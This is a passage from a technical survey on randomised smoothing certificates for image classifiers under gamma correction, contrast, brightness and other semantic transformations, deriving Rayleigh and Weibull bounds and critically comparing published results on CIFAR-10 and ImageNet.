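If σ only moves the centre, the Rayleigh distribution must have a fixed width, which we can find by taking logarithms. The derivation in the rest of this section, including the Weibull certificate, is not in the paper by Muravev and Petiushko. A short literature search for smoothing with Gumbel or Weibull noise found no published version.

Let b = log β. With a median of 1, β exceeds z with probability 2^(−z²), and therefore

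P(b > s) = 2^(−e^(2s))

The variable b follows a mirror image of the Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extremes such as the highest flood of the year. Changing σ only adds a constant to b, so the standard deviation of b is π/(2√6), or about 0.64, for every σ.

An attack of γ adds log γ to b, so smoothing a multiplicative parameter with Rayleigh noise is the same as smoothing its logarithm with additive noise that is skewed, with a long left tail. About 3.4% of draws give a b below −1.5 (a power below 0.22), while fewer than one in a million give a b above 1.5 (a power above 4.48).

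The long tail extends the certificate towards small powers. At p_A = 0.9, the Rayleigh certificate allows log γ to range from −0.94 to 0.60. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would allow −0.82 to 0.82, or powers from 0.44 to 2.27. For an equal p_A, the skew therefore allows slightly more lightening but reduces the allowed darkening by a larger amount. Whether p_A would be equal depends on how well the base classifier handles each kind of noise, which has to be measured.

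Logarithms also show how far the proof extends. The threshold argument needs the ratio of the shifted density to the original one to change in only one direction, whatever the size of the shift. This holds exactly when the logarithm of the density is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. For b, that logarithm is 2s − (log 2) · e^(2s) plus a constant, which is concave. For Gaussian noise it is a downward parabola, which is concave too. Any noise on log γ that passes this test gives, with p_B = 1 − p_A, the certificate

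γ₁ = (quantile of β at 1 − p_A) / (median of β)

γ₂ = (quantile of β at p_A) / (median of β)

A defender could draw 1/β instead of β, which reverses the skew. At p_A = 0.9 the certificate then runs from 0.55 to 2.56, the reciprocals of the Rayleigh end points. Muravev and Petiushko also tried this inverse Rayleigh distribution.

Muravev and Petiushko describe their work as the first, to their knowledge, to study asymmetrical distributions in randomised smoothing. This claim needs some qualification, because the exponential noise that Li and colleagues used for Gaussian blur is strongly asymmetrical. However, blur parameters lie on only one side of the identity, whereas gamma correction allows attacks on both sides, so skewed noise there favours one direction of attack over the other.

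### An adjustable width from the Weibull distribution

A fixed width of 0.64 is a practical handicap. With Gaussian noise, a user who expects only mild attacks can choose a small standard deviation, so the base classifier receives only mildly altered pictures. Muravev and Petiushko list as an open problem finding a family of distributions for multiplicative parameters whose variance the user can adjust, as with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise.

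The Weibull distribution supplies one. Take a Rayleigh draw with a median of 1 and raise it to the power 2/k, for some positive number k. The result has a Weibull distribution with shape k, and it exceeds z with probability

2^(−z^k)

Raising β to the power 2/k multiplies log β by 2/k, so the standard deviation of log β becomes 1.28/k. The density ratio still changes in only one direction, and every step of the proof goes through with γ^k in place of γ². The square roots in the closed form become k-th roots:

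γ₁ = (log₂(1/p_A))^(1/k)

γ₂ = (log₂(1/(1 − p_A)))^(1/k)

Setting k = 2 recovers the Rayleigh certificate, and k = 1 gives the exponential distribution that Muravev and Petiushko rejected for gamma correction. If the defender has a separate bound p_B, the two-term equations still hold with k in place of 2.

| Shape k | Standard deviation of log β | Middle 95% of powers | Certificate at p_A = 0.9 | Certificate at p_A = 0.99 |
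|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 1.28 | 0.04 to 5.32 | 0.15 to 3.32 | 0.01 to 6.64 |
| 2 (Rayleigh) | 0.64 | 0.19 to 2.31 | 0.39 to 1.82 | 0.12 to 2.58 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.44 to 1.52 | 0.62 to 1.35 | 0.35 to 1.61 |

For a given p_A, a smaller k always certifies more, but the base classifier must then label more extreme pictures, which tends to lower p_A. With k = 1, certifying a doubling of γ requires a p_A of 0.75, but one picture in 16 has a power above 4. With k = 4, powers above 2 almost never occur, but certifying a doubling requires a p_A of 0.99998. The best k depends on the range a user needs to cover, as does the best σ for Gaussian noise. For attacks between 0.8 and 1.25, for example, k = 4 requires a p_A of 0.82 on pictures that are mostly easy to recognise, while k = 2 requires 0.66 on harder ones.

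The Weibull family combines the adjustable width of log-normal noise with skew. The skew is the same for every k, since changing k only stretches or compresses the curve of log β. Varying the skew as well would require a third parameter, which the generalised gamma distribution has. This distribution includes the Weibull distributions as special cases and approaches the log-normal in the limit. Its density passes the same concavity test, so the quantile formula applies to it too.

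The numerical procedure of Korzh and colleagues should also work for Weibull noise, because it requires only that the smoothing distribution be smooth. How much a better choice of k would increase certified accuracy is an open empirical question.

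## Which smoothing distribution certifies more

The smoothing distribution determines how wide an interval a given p_A certifies. It also affects p_A itself, because it determines which altered images the base classifier has to label. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (Shu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for pixel noise, between a certifying step and a sampling step.

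### The interval at equal p_A

Within any family of distributions, wider noise certifies more at the same p_A, so a comparison between families needs noise of equal spread. In the table below, every distribution has the same spread as Rayleigh noise, for which the standard deviation of log β is fixed at 0.64.

Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise here apply to log β and have a mean of 0. Laplace noise has a sharp peak and long tails, and uniform noise is spread evenly between −L and L. Li and colleagues derived certificates for both on additive parameters, and these carry over to log γ. With p_B = 1 − p_A, the largest certified size of log γ is

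Laplace: R = −b · log(2(1 − p_A))

Uniform: R = L · (2p_A − 1)

where b is the standard deviation divided by √2. The uniform formula is easy to check. An attack of size |log γ| removes a share |log γ|/(2L) of the original draws and replaces them with draws from outside the original range. In the worst case, the base classifier answered A on all the draws that disappeared and answers something else on all the new ones. A keeps its majority as long as p_A minus that share exceeds one half.

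| Noise (spread 0.64) | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh | 0.86 to 1.15 | 0.39 to 1.82 | 0.12 to 2.58 |
| Inverse Rayleigh | 0.87 to 1.16 | 0.55 to 2.56 | 0.39 to 8.30 |
| Gaussian | 0.85 to 1.18 | 0.44 to 2.27 | 0.22 to 4.45 |
| Laplace | 0.90 to 1.11 | 0.48 to 2.07 | 0.17 to 5.89 |
| Uniform | 0.80 to 1.25 | 0.41 to 2.43 | 0.34 to 2.97 |

The differences between the Rayleigh and Gaussian certificates are larger at p_A = 0.99. The Rayleigh certificate extends further below 1 than the Gaussian only if the base classifier is fairly confident. If p_A is less than about 0.72, the Gaussian interval extends slightly further at both ends.

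The tails of the distributions explain most of this pattern, because the ends of each certificate are quantiles, and when p_A is near 1 those quantiles are far from the centre. The logarithm of a Rayleigh draw has a long left tail that falls off exponentially, like a Laplace tail, and a right tail even shorter than a Gaussian one. Uniform noise has no tails, so although it gives the widest interval at p_A = 0.6, its certificate would only run from 0.33 to 3.04 even at p_A = 1.

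The best distribution in theory depends on the attacks a user expects. Certifying both a halving and a doubling of γ requires a p_A above 0.81 with uniform noise, 0.86 with Gaussian, 0.89 with Laplace and 0.94 with Rayleigh. For a lopsided range from 0.25 to 1.5, Rayleigh noise requires the lowest p_A, at 0.958. Laplace noise requires 0.976 and Gaussian noise 0.985, while uniform noise of this width can't certify the range.

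However, one can widen the Gaussian noise. With a standard deviation of 0.73 instead of 0.64, the Gaussian certificate at p_A = 0.9 also starts at 0.39, and it ends at 2.56, well beyond the Rayleigh certificate. But wider noise usually lowers p_A. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) points out that if robustness were the only goal, the best choice would be arbitrarily wide noise, and the smoothed classifier would then give roughly the same answer for every picture.

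### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Muravev and Petiushko compared the distributions by training a ResNet-110, a 110-layer image classifier, for each one. They tried several widths of uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise on log γ. Training included consistency regularisation, which penalises a network for giving different answers on different random copies of the same image. They then certified 500 randomly chosen test images, with 100,000 samples and an error rate of α = 0.001. Because each network was trained for its own noise, the certified accuracy reflects both the width of the intervals and p_A.

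Rayleigh noise gave higher certified accuracy than all its competitors for small γ, but not over the whole range. Muravev and Petiushko conclude that it "cannot be consistently outperformed", meaning that no alternative they tried did better at every γ. This is a weaker claim than saying Rayleigh noise is better, since several distributions can meet that standard at once if each leads at some γ.

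Rayleigh noise's lead for small factors is still informative because it doesn't come from more careful tuning. Rayleigh noise had only one width, while its competitors had several to choose from. But a Gaussian or Laplace distribution with an untested width might have matched it. Chance also affects the results. With 500 images and a certified accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, before counting random differences in training.

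Certified accuracy at a single γ also does not measure how far certificates extend in the other direction. An image counts as certified at γ = 0.2 even if its certificate stops at γ = 1.5. For a user who needs protection on both sides, the share of images whose certificates cover the whole range is a better basis for comparison.

Muravev and Petiushko report one such figure for a smaller network, ResNet-20, with Rayleigh noise. The network classified 81% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with certificates covering 0.154 to 2.44. Both ends of that range require a p_A of about 0.984, so the network was confident enough on most images for the long left tail to help. At the same p_A, Gaussian noise with a spread of 0.64 would certify about 0.25 to 4, and reaching 0.154 would require a p_A of 0.998. Muravev and Petiushko give no matching figure for Gaussian noise, so we don't know how its p_A would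 compare.

### Why darkening is harder than lightening

The inverse Rayleigh distribution's certificates are the reciprocals of the Rayleigh ones, so comparing the two distributions gives a cleaner test of how the base classifier handles darkening and lightening. If a network handled darkening by a factor γ and lightening by 1/γ equally well, the two certified accuracy curves would be mirror images.

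Muravev and Petiushko ran this test with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. As expected, inverse Rayleigh noise gave better certificates for large factors than for small ones, but its certificates for large factors were worse than those Rayleigh noise gave for the corresponding small factors. Because the formulas are exact reciprocals, the difference must come from p_A, apart from chance variation. About 4% of inverse Rayleigh draws are above 4 and about 4% of Rayleigh draws are below 1/4, and the networks seem to have classified the dark pictures less reliably than the light ones.

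Muravev and Petiushko explain this by the effect on a mid-grey pixel, which γ = 10 maps to about 0.001, close to 0, while γ = 0.1 maps it to about 0.93, further from 1. They argue that large factors therefore push different images closer together in ℓ2 distance, which makes them harder to tell apart. For example, the difference between pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 shrinks from 0.2 to 0.006 with γ = 10 and to 0.038 with γ = 0.1.

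The argument works for mid-grey values but not for bright ones. Darkening with γ = 10 moves values of 0.90 and 0.95 apart, to 0.35 and 0.60, while lightening with γ = 0.1 brings them closer together, to about 0.990 and 0.995. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their standard deviation would be 0.20 after the darkening and 0.08 after the lightening. Unrelated pictures would then be further apart on average in the dark versions, so ℓ2 distance is unlikely to be the full explanation.

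A more likely cause is that darkening wipes out detail in the darker half of the brightness range. With γ = 10, all values from 0 to 0.5 end up between 0 and 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. With γ = 0.1, values from 0.5 to 1 still span 0.067, or about 17 levels. An object in shadow would nearly vanish when darkened, whereas a bright object would keep some faint detail when brightened. Measuring the network's accuracy at several fixed gamma factors, separately for dark and bright pictures, would test this.

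The Rayleigh distribution's long tail lies on the side that the networks handle better. It extends the certificate towards small factors without requiring the network to label many very dark images.

Muravev and Petiushko also recommend Rayleigh noise for resizing. But small factors shrink the image, which is more harmful than enlarging it, so the long tail would fall on the more harmful side and probably lower p_A. By analogy with gamma correction, the inverse Rayleigh distribution might suit resizing better. They tested neither distribution for resizing.

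### Other evidence for fitting noise to the transformation

The exponential noise that Li and colleagues used for Gaussian blur shows the benefit of skew more clearly. At p_A = 0.9, exponential noise with a standard deviation of 1 certifies a change of 1.61 towards more blur, while Gaussian noise certifies 1.28. Towards less blur, the exponential noise would certify only 0.59. This smaller bound doesn't matter for blur, because an attacker can only add it, but it does matter for gamma correction.

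Li and colleagues compared exponential, uniform and folded Gaussian noise (the absolute value of a Gaussian draw), keeping the variance and the other training and certification settings the same. Exponential noise had the highest average certified radius on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. This is firmer evidence than the gamma comparison because the result held on three datasets, though each was tested at only one noise level.

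The noise level can matter more than the shape. For blur with a squared radius of up to 36 on ImageNet, Li and colleagues tried three exponential distributions:

| Mean of the exponential noise | p_A needed | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9996 | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 0.986 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 0.917 | 53.2% | 48.4% |

The p_A column follows from their formula. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was highest with a mean of 5, but almost no p_A was high enough for a certificate. Raising the mean from 10 to 20 made the requirement much easier to meet, but certified accuracy fell because the network made more mistakes.

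**Pixel noise.** Yang and colleagues developed a general theory of which noise suits each measure of pixel distance. They proved that the best noise has contours shaped like a Wulff crystal, the shape that minimizes a crystal's surface energy. This shape is a sphere for ℓ2 distance and a cube for ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes in all pixel values. Their experiments agreed with the theory. On ImageNet, uniform noise with cubic contours had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ1 radius of 1, compared with 40% for the Laplace noise of earlier work. At a radius of 4, the figures were 25% and 14%. For ℓ2 distance, none of the alternatives they tried beat Gaussian noise.

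This theory is of little use for gamma correction. It covers only symmetric noise, which excludes the Rayleigh distribution, and it proves optimality only for images whose p_A is barely above one half. It also cannot rank the symmetric distributions, because Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise over a single parameter all have the same contours, centred on 0.

Results for pixel noise can be misleading for multiplicative transformations. Shu and colleagues varied the exponent in the Gaussian density, which is normally 2, while keeping the average squared length of the noise constant. In one dimension, an exponent of 1 gives Laplace noise, and very large exponents approach uniform noise. The exponent made almost no difference on ImageNet, where certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 was between 37.9% and 38.0% for exponents of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

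This happens because noise with about 150,000 components, one for each colour value, barely varies in total length. With Gaussian noise, the squared length is within 1% of its average in more than 99% of draws. Changing the exponent therefore leaves the noise at nearly the same distance from the picture. Noise on a single gamma parameter doesn't average out this way, so the shape of its distribution matters much more. At p_A = 0.99, the certificate starts at 0.17 with Laplace noise and at 0.34 with uniform noise of the same spread.

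Shu and colleagues also tested a second family of distributions, which puts more of the noise close to the original image. They used it in a version of smoothing that collects votes under two noise distributions instead of one. Raising the exponent from 2 to 8 increased certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4 percentage points, from 2.2% to 8.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 3.25. Ordinary Gaussian noise still did better at that radius, reaching 10.1%.

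The theoretical analysis had favoured smaller exponents, on the assumption that the base classifier is almost always right when the noise is mild. Real networks did not meet this assumption well, and larger exponents worked better. For gamma correction, a ranking of smoothing distributions at equal p_A could also reverse when a real network labels the altered images.

Recent work on pixel noise has moved from finding one good distribution to adjusting its parameters. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* gives each pixel its own noise level and trains neural networks to choose the levels. It reports a relative improvement in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% over earlier methods at large radii. Sun and colleagues choose a separate noise level for each input.

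For gamma correction, this could mean using weaker noise on pictures that quickly become unrecognisable when darkened. But the noise strength must stay the same when an attacker alters the picture. If it depended on average brightness, for example, a gamma correction could change the smoothing distribution, and the certificate computed for the original picture would no longer apply.

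## Certifying several parameters at once

Separate certificates for gamma correction and contrast don't protect a picture against both changes together. The gamma certificate covers pictures of the form x^γ and the contrast certificate covers c·x, but making both changes produces c·x^γ, which usually has neither form. To cover combinations, the defender has to randomise all the parameters at once. The worst-case argument still works, but it requires comparing distributions in two or more dimensions, and the comparison depends on how the parameters combine.

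### When the order matters

Li and colleagues write a brightness shift b followed by a contrast change e^k as e^k(x + b). If the attacker uses k₁ and b₁ and the defender then draws k₂ and b₂, the result is

e^(k₂) · (e^(k₁)(x + b₁) + b₂) = e^(k₁+k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) · b₂)

Composing two transformations adds their contrast parameters but not their brightness parameters. For example, if the attacker adds 0.1 to a pixel value of 0.2 and then doubles the result, the pixel becomes 0.6, and the defender's shift of 0.1 raises it to 0.7. A single transformation that doubles the contrast would need a shift of 0.15 to produce 0.7, because adding 0.1 after the doubling has the same effect as adding 0.05 before it. If the defender's 0.1 were added before the doubling, the result would be 0.8.

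For gamma correction followed by contrast scaling, the composition is

c₂ · (c₁ · x^γ₁)^γ₂ = c₂ · c₁^γ₂ · x^(γ₁γ₂)

Here the powers multiply, but the defender's random power also acts on the attacker's contrast factor. If the attacker halves the contrast of an image x and the defender then squares the result, the image becomes 0.25x². If the squaring came first, it would be 0.5x².

Contrast with brightness and gamma with contrast are both resolvable, since two applications of either pair are equivalent to a single application of the same pair. However, neither pair is additive, even after taking logarithms of the parameters. The two pairs pose the same problem, because the logarithm of c·x^γ is log c + γ · log x. Gamma with contrast therefore multiplies the logarithm of a pixel value by one number and adds another, just as contrast with brightness does to the value itself.

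### Rayleigh noise on independent parameters

Muravev and Petiushko prove a version of their Rayleigh theorem for n parameters, each with its own independent draw βᵢ from the same Rayleigh distribution. With p_B = 1 − p_A, it has two steps. For an attack (γ₁, …, γₙ), find the number r for which

P((1 − 1/γ₁²)β₁² + … + (1 − 1/γₙ²)βₙ² ≤ r) = p_A

The label is then safe if

P((γ₁² − 1)β₁² + … + (γₙ² − 1)βₙ² ≤ r) > 1/2

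The squares come from the density ratio, whose logarithm for one parameter is a constant plus a multiple of z². Ratios for independent parameters multiply, so their logarithms add, and the worst base classifier predicts A wherever a weighted sum of squares is below r. The attack replaces each βᵢ with γᵢβᵢ, which changes the weights. If the runner-up has a separate bound, the theorem uses a second threshold for class B.

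Muravev and Petiushko leave the region to be found numerically and report no experiments with it. They also require each parameter to multiply only its own counterpart, which rules out combining gamma correction with contrast changes. Applying a separate gamma correction to each colour channel does meet this requirement, and it changes the colour balance as well as the brightness.

The certified region for two parameters is easy to calculate because the square of a Rayleigh variable has an exponential distribution. The table compares its limits at p_A = 0.9 with those for Gaussian noise on the logarithms with the same standard deviation, 0.64. The Gaussian certificate covers every attack with (log γ₁)² + (log γ₂)² < R².

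| Attack on two parameters | Rayleigh limit | Gaussian limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one only | 1.82 | 2.27 |
| Lower one only | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Raise both equally | 1.52 each | 1.79 each |
| Lower both equally | 0.56 each | 0.56 each |
| Raise one, lower the other by the same factor | 1.63 and 0.61 | 1.79 and 0.56 |

At this p_A, Rayleigh noise loses its advantage in lightening when both parameters fall together, because adding independent draws averages out some of the skew that produced the advantage. At p_A = 0.99 some advantage remains, with a lower limit for each parameter of 0.30 under Rayleigh noise and 0.35 under Gaussian noise. With three colour channels and p_A = 0.9, the Rayleigh certificate for an equal change in all three channels covers only 0.64 to 1.41. Since Gaussian noise also has a simple formula for any number of such parameters, the case for Rayleigh noise is weaker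 here than for a single gamma factor.

### A Gaussian bridge for contrast and brightness

Suppose the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ in contrast and τ in brightness. Under the composition rule for these two transformations, an attack (k, b) moves the centre of the noise from (0, 0) to (k, b) and changes the standard deviation of the brightness noise from τ to e^(−k)τ. Li and colleagues found a direct comparison of the noise distributions before and after the attack analytically intractable, so they split it into two steps, using an intermediate Gaussian with the new spread but the old centre.

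The first step asks how far p_A can fall when only the spread changes. Lowering the contrast widens the brightness noise, so the worst classifier answers A only for shifts near zero. Raising the contrast narrows the noise, and the worst classifier answers A only for large shifts. The lower bounds on the new probability are

for k ≤ 0: p̃_A = 2Φ(e^k · Φ⁻¹((1 + p_A)/2)) − 1

for k > 0: p̃_A = 2 − 2Φ(e^k · Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A/2))

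With p_A = 0.9, a contrast factor of 1.4 lowers the bound only to 0.86, but a factor of 0.6 lowers it to 0.68.

The second step is an ordinary shift of a Gaussian. With p̃_B = 1 − p̃_A, the label is safe if

√((k/σ)² + (e^k · b/τ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃_A)

The product e^k · b is the amount that the attack finally adds to each pixel value after the contrast change.

Suppose σ and τ are both 0.6, and the attacker multiplies the contrast by 0.6 and adds 0.4. The left side is 1.08, so p̃_A must exceed 0.86. By the first step, this requires p_A to exceed 0.986. With a contrast factor of 1.4 instead, a p_A of 0.862 is enough.

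Much of that requirement comes from bounding the attack in two steps. The worst classifier for the first step answers A only for small brightness shifts, while the worst for the second has a slanted straight boundary. No single classifier is both, so the combined bound is too pessimistic. Comparing the original and attacked distributions directly, by numerical integration, lowers the requirement for the same attack to about 0.93. The certificate of Li and colleagues is valid, but it fails to certify pictures with a p_A between about 0.93 and 0.986.

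Their results are still far better than earlier ones. In the table, both parameters vary over the stated range.

| Dataset | Contrast and brightness | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±50% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±40% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet | ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% |

Two earlier methods, which bound a network's internal values instead of sampling, certified at most 0.4% of MNIST images, even for changes of only ±30%.

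The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is 7.0 percentage points on ImageNet, compared with 0.4 points for brightness alone. Stronger attacks might close some of the gap, but a loose certificate would produce the same pattern.

**Carrying the certificate over to gamma.** Li and colleagues don't certify gamma correction, but because the two pairs of transformations share the same algebra, their certificate covers gamma with contrast too. The defender draws k and b from the same Gaussians and gives the base classifier (e^b · x)^(e^k), which scales the contrast first and then applies the power. An attack c·x^γ is safe if

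√((log γ/σ)² + (log c/τ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃_A)

with γ in place of e^k in the formulas for p̃_A. The worked example carries over as well. With σ = τ = 0.6, an attack with γ = 0.6 and a contrast factor of 1.49, whose logarithm is 0.4, requires a p_A of 0.986.

The combination of four changes, Gaussian blur, translation, brightness and contrast, is still resolvable. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of images for a squared blur radius of up to 10, a translation of up to 10 pixels, and contrast and brightness changes of up to 20%. Accuracy under adaptive attacks was 47.4%. Adding a parameter reduces certified accuracy less when the certificate for the original one already limits it. Certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30° was 30.4%, and adding brightness changes of up to 20% lowered it only to 26.8%.

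### Bounding the speed along a path

Korzh and colleagues replace the separate derivation for each combination with one numerical procedure. Let h(β) be the probability that the smoothed classifier assigns to class A after an attack β, which may have several parameters. At the identity β₀, h equals p_A. As the attacker moves away from β₀ along a smooth path, the distribution of the combined parameters changes gradually, so h can fall only at a limited rate.

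At each point on the path, the worst base classifier is the one that has the current value of h and loses it fastest. The method bounds that speed by a product of two factors:

speed ≤ u(h) · w(β)

The factor u depends only on the current probability, and w only on the position in parameter space. Two integrals turn this speed limit into a certificate:

ξ(h) = ∫ dh / u(h)

ĝ(β) = the integral of w along the path from β₀ to β

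This ξ is a different function from the one in the general theorem of Li and colleagues. It converts a probability into a distance. Before the attack, all the other classes together have a probability of at most 1 − p_A, and they need one half to take the majority. The label is therefore safe along the whole path if

ĝ(β) < ξ(1/2) − ξ(1 − p_A)

The right side is the distance the other classes have to cover, and the left side is the furthest they can get.

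The additive Gaussian case is a good check, because the answer is known. Let a single parameter have Gaussian noise with standard deviation κ. The worst classifier at every point has one threshold, and its probability changes at a speed equal to the height of the noise density at that threshold. Writing φ for the standard bell curve, this gives

u(h) = φ(Φ⁻¹(h)) / κ and w(β) = 1

ξ(h) = κ · Φ⁻¹(h) and ĝ(β) = |β|

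Since Φ⁻¹(1/2) is 0 and −Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) equals Φ⁻¹(p_A), the condition becomes |β| < κ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), the usual Gaussian radius. (The published formula for the speed lacks a minus sign in its exponent, but the published ξ is correct.)

With κ = 0.4 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.51, as before. The probability can fall at a rate of up to 1.00 per unit of brightness when h is 0.5, but only up to 0.44 when h is 0.9. A proof that ignored this dependence on h and assumed the maximum rate throughout would certify a radius of only 0.40.

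For gamma correction alone with Rayleigh noise, the same calculation in log γ gives exactly the closed-form end points of Muravev and Petiushko. The procedure is more general, however, because it needs only the smoothing density and the derivatives of the rule that combines the parameters, so it handles gamma with contrast without a new theorem. For several parameters, the speed limit may not split into a factor for h and a factor for β. The method then takes the largest ratio over all β, which keeps the bound valid but loosens it.

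Checking one end point certifies only the path that leads to it, so the defender has to check many end points to cover a rectangle of parameters. Korzh and colleagues tried grids of 11, 41 and 101 points per parameter and found little difference in certified accuracy.

### Results on ImageNet

Korzh and colleagues fine-tuned a 50-layer network for each transformation and certified 500 ImageNet images using 1,000 random copies of each. The table compares their certified accuracy with that of earlier methods where the paper gives a number.

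| Transformation and range | Korzh and colleagues | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma 1 to 2 | 66% | 54% (Muravev and Petiushko) |
| Gamma 0.5 to 1 | 66% | 61% (Muravev and Petiushko) |
| Contrast 0.6 to 1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 62% | 59% (Li and colleagues) |
| Gamma 0.8 to 1.4, contrast 0.6 to 2 | 62% | none |
| Brightness ±0.2, translation ±56 pixels | 46% | 2% (Li and colleagues) |
| Contrast 0.8 to 1.2, translation ±25 pixels | 9% | none |

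The 62% certified for gamma with contrast is the most useful result, because a photo editor could easily produce that combination. The comparisons with earlier methods are harder to interpret.

For gamma alone, the lead over Rayleigh smoothing is 12 points for darkening and 5 for lightening. This lead can't come from a better proof, because the closed form is already tight. For the same ranges, an earlier version of the paper reported leads of only 3 points for darkening (36% against 33%) and 1 point for lightening (36% against 35%).

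The two equal figures of 66% also need an explanation, because Rayleigh noise requires a p_A of 0.9375 to cover γ = 2 but only 0.841 to cover γ = 0.5. Equal accuracy would mean that almost no correctly labelled picture had a p_A between those values. The results for Muravev and Petiushko's method differed by 7 points between the two ranges.

The paper gives Rayleigh(0.1) as the smoothing distribution for gamma but doesn't define the 0.1. If it is the scale σ, the median power is only 0.12, and a mid-grey value of 0.5 becomes 0.92 in a typical random copy. That would be a strange choice, since a scale of 0.85 puts the median at 1, but it would be valid because the scale cancels out of the certificate for gamma alone.

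The result for gamma with contrast supports this reading. The logarithm of the defender's contrast factor has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker may double the contrast, which shifts the logarithm by 0.69. This shift is about seven standard deviations, far more than 1,000 samples can certify. But if the contrast change follows the gamma correction, as in c·x^γ, the defender's power also acts on the attacker's contrast factor. A power of 0.12 reduces a doubling to a factor of about 1.09, which shifts the logarithm by 0.08. A median power of 1 would leave the shift at 0.69.

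**Brightness with translation.** Brightness shifts and translations both combine by addition, so the Gaussian formula is already exact, and a better proof can't explain the jump from 2% to 46%. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 for brightness and 30 pixels for each direction of translation. Certifying against an attack that moves the picture 56 pixels both sideways and vertically and shifts the brightness by 0.2 requires a p_A of 0.996. Even if all 1,000 copies are classified the same way, the lower confidence bound on p_A is only 0.992. The 46% can therefore be correct only for a smaller region, such as translations of up to 56 pixels in total distance, which require a p_A of 0.973.

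Korzh and colleagues attribute low figures such as the 9% for contrast with translation to over-smoothing, in which the random changes are so strong that the correct class often gets less than half the votes and the method can't certify anything. This explains the missing certificates, but not why this pair does so much worse than others. The figure was 46% for brightness noise of 0.4 with the same translation noise, and 62% for contrast noise of 0.6 with brightness noise of 0.6. Training may have failed for this combination, and comparing several training runs could show whether it did.

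### Errors in the estimated bounds

A closed-form certificate has one source of statistical error, the estimate of p_A, and the Clopper–Pearson bound controls it. The path method has a second because, for most combinations, it also estimates ξ and ĝ by sampling. It draws random parameters, calculates how fast the logarithm of the density changes at each one, and sorts the results. The estimated worst classifier assigns class A to the draws with the fastest change until their share reaches h. If the sample misses some fast changes, the estimated speed limit is too low and the certificate too wide.

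Korzh and colleagues analyse this error with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far an empirical distribution can be from the true one. Keeping every estimated probability within 0.01 of the truth, with a failure rate below 0.001, requires about 38,000 samples. Reducing the error to 0.001 requires 3.8 million, because ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many samples.

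Those numbers apply to probabilities, but the worst classifier depends on quantiles, and the authors acknowledge that the inequality gives no guarantee for them. Near the ends of the distribution, a small error in a probability can produce a large error in the quantile. For a standard normal distribution, an error of 0.01 around a probability of 0.9 moves the quantile from 1.28 to between 1.23 and 1.34. Around 0.99, the same error moves it from 2.33 to between 2.05 and infinity. The authors' other error estimates shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, but they rely on large-sample approximations.

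The procedure also evaluates its bounds on a grid of attack parameters and interpolates between the points. In a test with contrast and brightness, a coarser grid gave a larger ĝ, which makes the certificate more conservative. It also gave a larger ξ, which could make the certificate overstate robustness. However, the condition uses the difference between two values of ξ, and this difference stabilized as the grid became finer.

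The stated error rate of 0.001 therefore applies only to the estimate of p_A, not to the whole certificate. A user could add a safety margin to ĝ, but a rigorous margin would require a proven bound on the sampling and interpolation errors. The closed form avoids this problem for gamma alone, and the Gaussian bridge avoids it for gamma with contrast but requires a higher p_A.

### Learning a transformation that does not compose

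None of these methods applies directly when two changes in a row don't amount to one. Hao and colleagues handle such cases by training a neural network to imitate the transformation. Their surrogate has the form

H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x))

where F₁ encodes the transformation parameter θ, F₂ encodes the picture, and H turns the sum of the two codes back into a picture. The defender adds Gaussian noise to θ and also to the sum inside the network. The noise inside the network has as many components as the picture has colour values, and it covers the part of the transformation that doesn't compose.

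When F₁ is linear, the certified radius is

R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2M)

The number M grows as the picture's code and the parameter's code respond more differently to a change in the parameter. More noise lowers M but also makes the pictures harder to label. In a test with rotational blur on CIFAR-10, with the parameter noise fixed at 0.5, raising the standard deviation of the internal noise from 0.10 to 0.25 cut certified accuracy from 48.4% to 18.3%.

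The method certified 82.5% of CIFAR-10 images against combined contrast and brightness changes, almost the same as the 82.4% that Li and colleagues certified. Its main advantage is that it also covers effects with no known composition rule. On CIFAR-10, it certified 45.3% of images for pixelation, 44.6% for zoom blur and 25.0% for defocus blur. Accuracy under adaptive attacks was 25.5% for defocus blur, so the certified percentage could rise only slightly without a better base classifier.

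The proof applies to the surrogate, which differs from the real transformation. If the two always differ by less than ε in ℓ2 distance, the radius shrinks by at most a factor of 1 − Aε, where A depends on the surrogate and not on the classifier. Hao and colleagues apply this correction to their results. However, the guarantee requires the error to stay below ε for every image and every parameter an attacker could choose, and measuring it on sample images doesn't prove that.

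## What sampling costs and what it limits

Certification time depends largely on how many random copies the defender draws to estimate p_A. This number also limits how large the certificate can be, because a finite sample cannot establish that p_A is arbitrarily close to 1, even if the network assigns every copy to the same class.

### The widest certificate that n copies allow

If the true probability of class A is p, all n copies vote for A with probability p^n. Setting this equal to the error rate α gives the Clopper–Pearson bound for a unanimous vote:

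p_A = α^(1/n)

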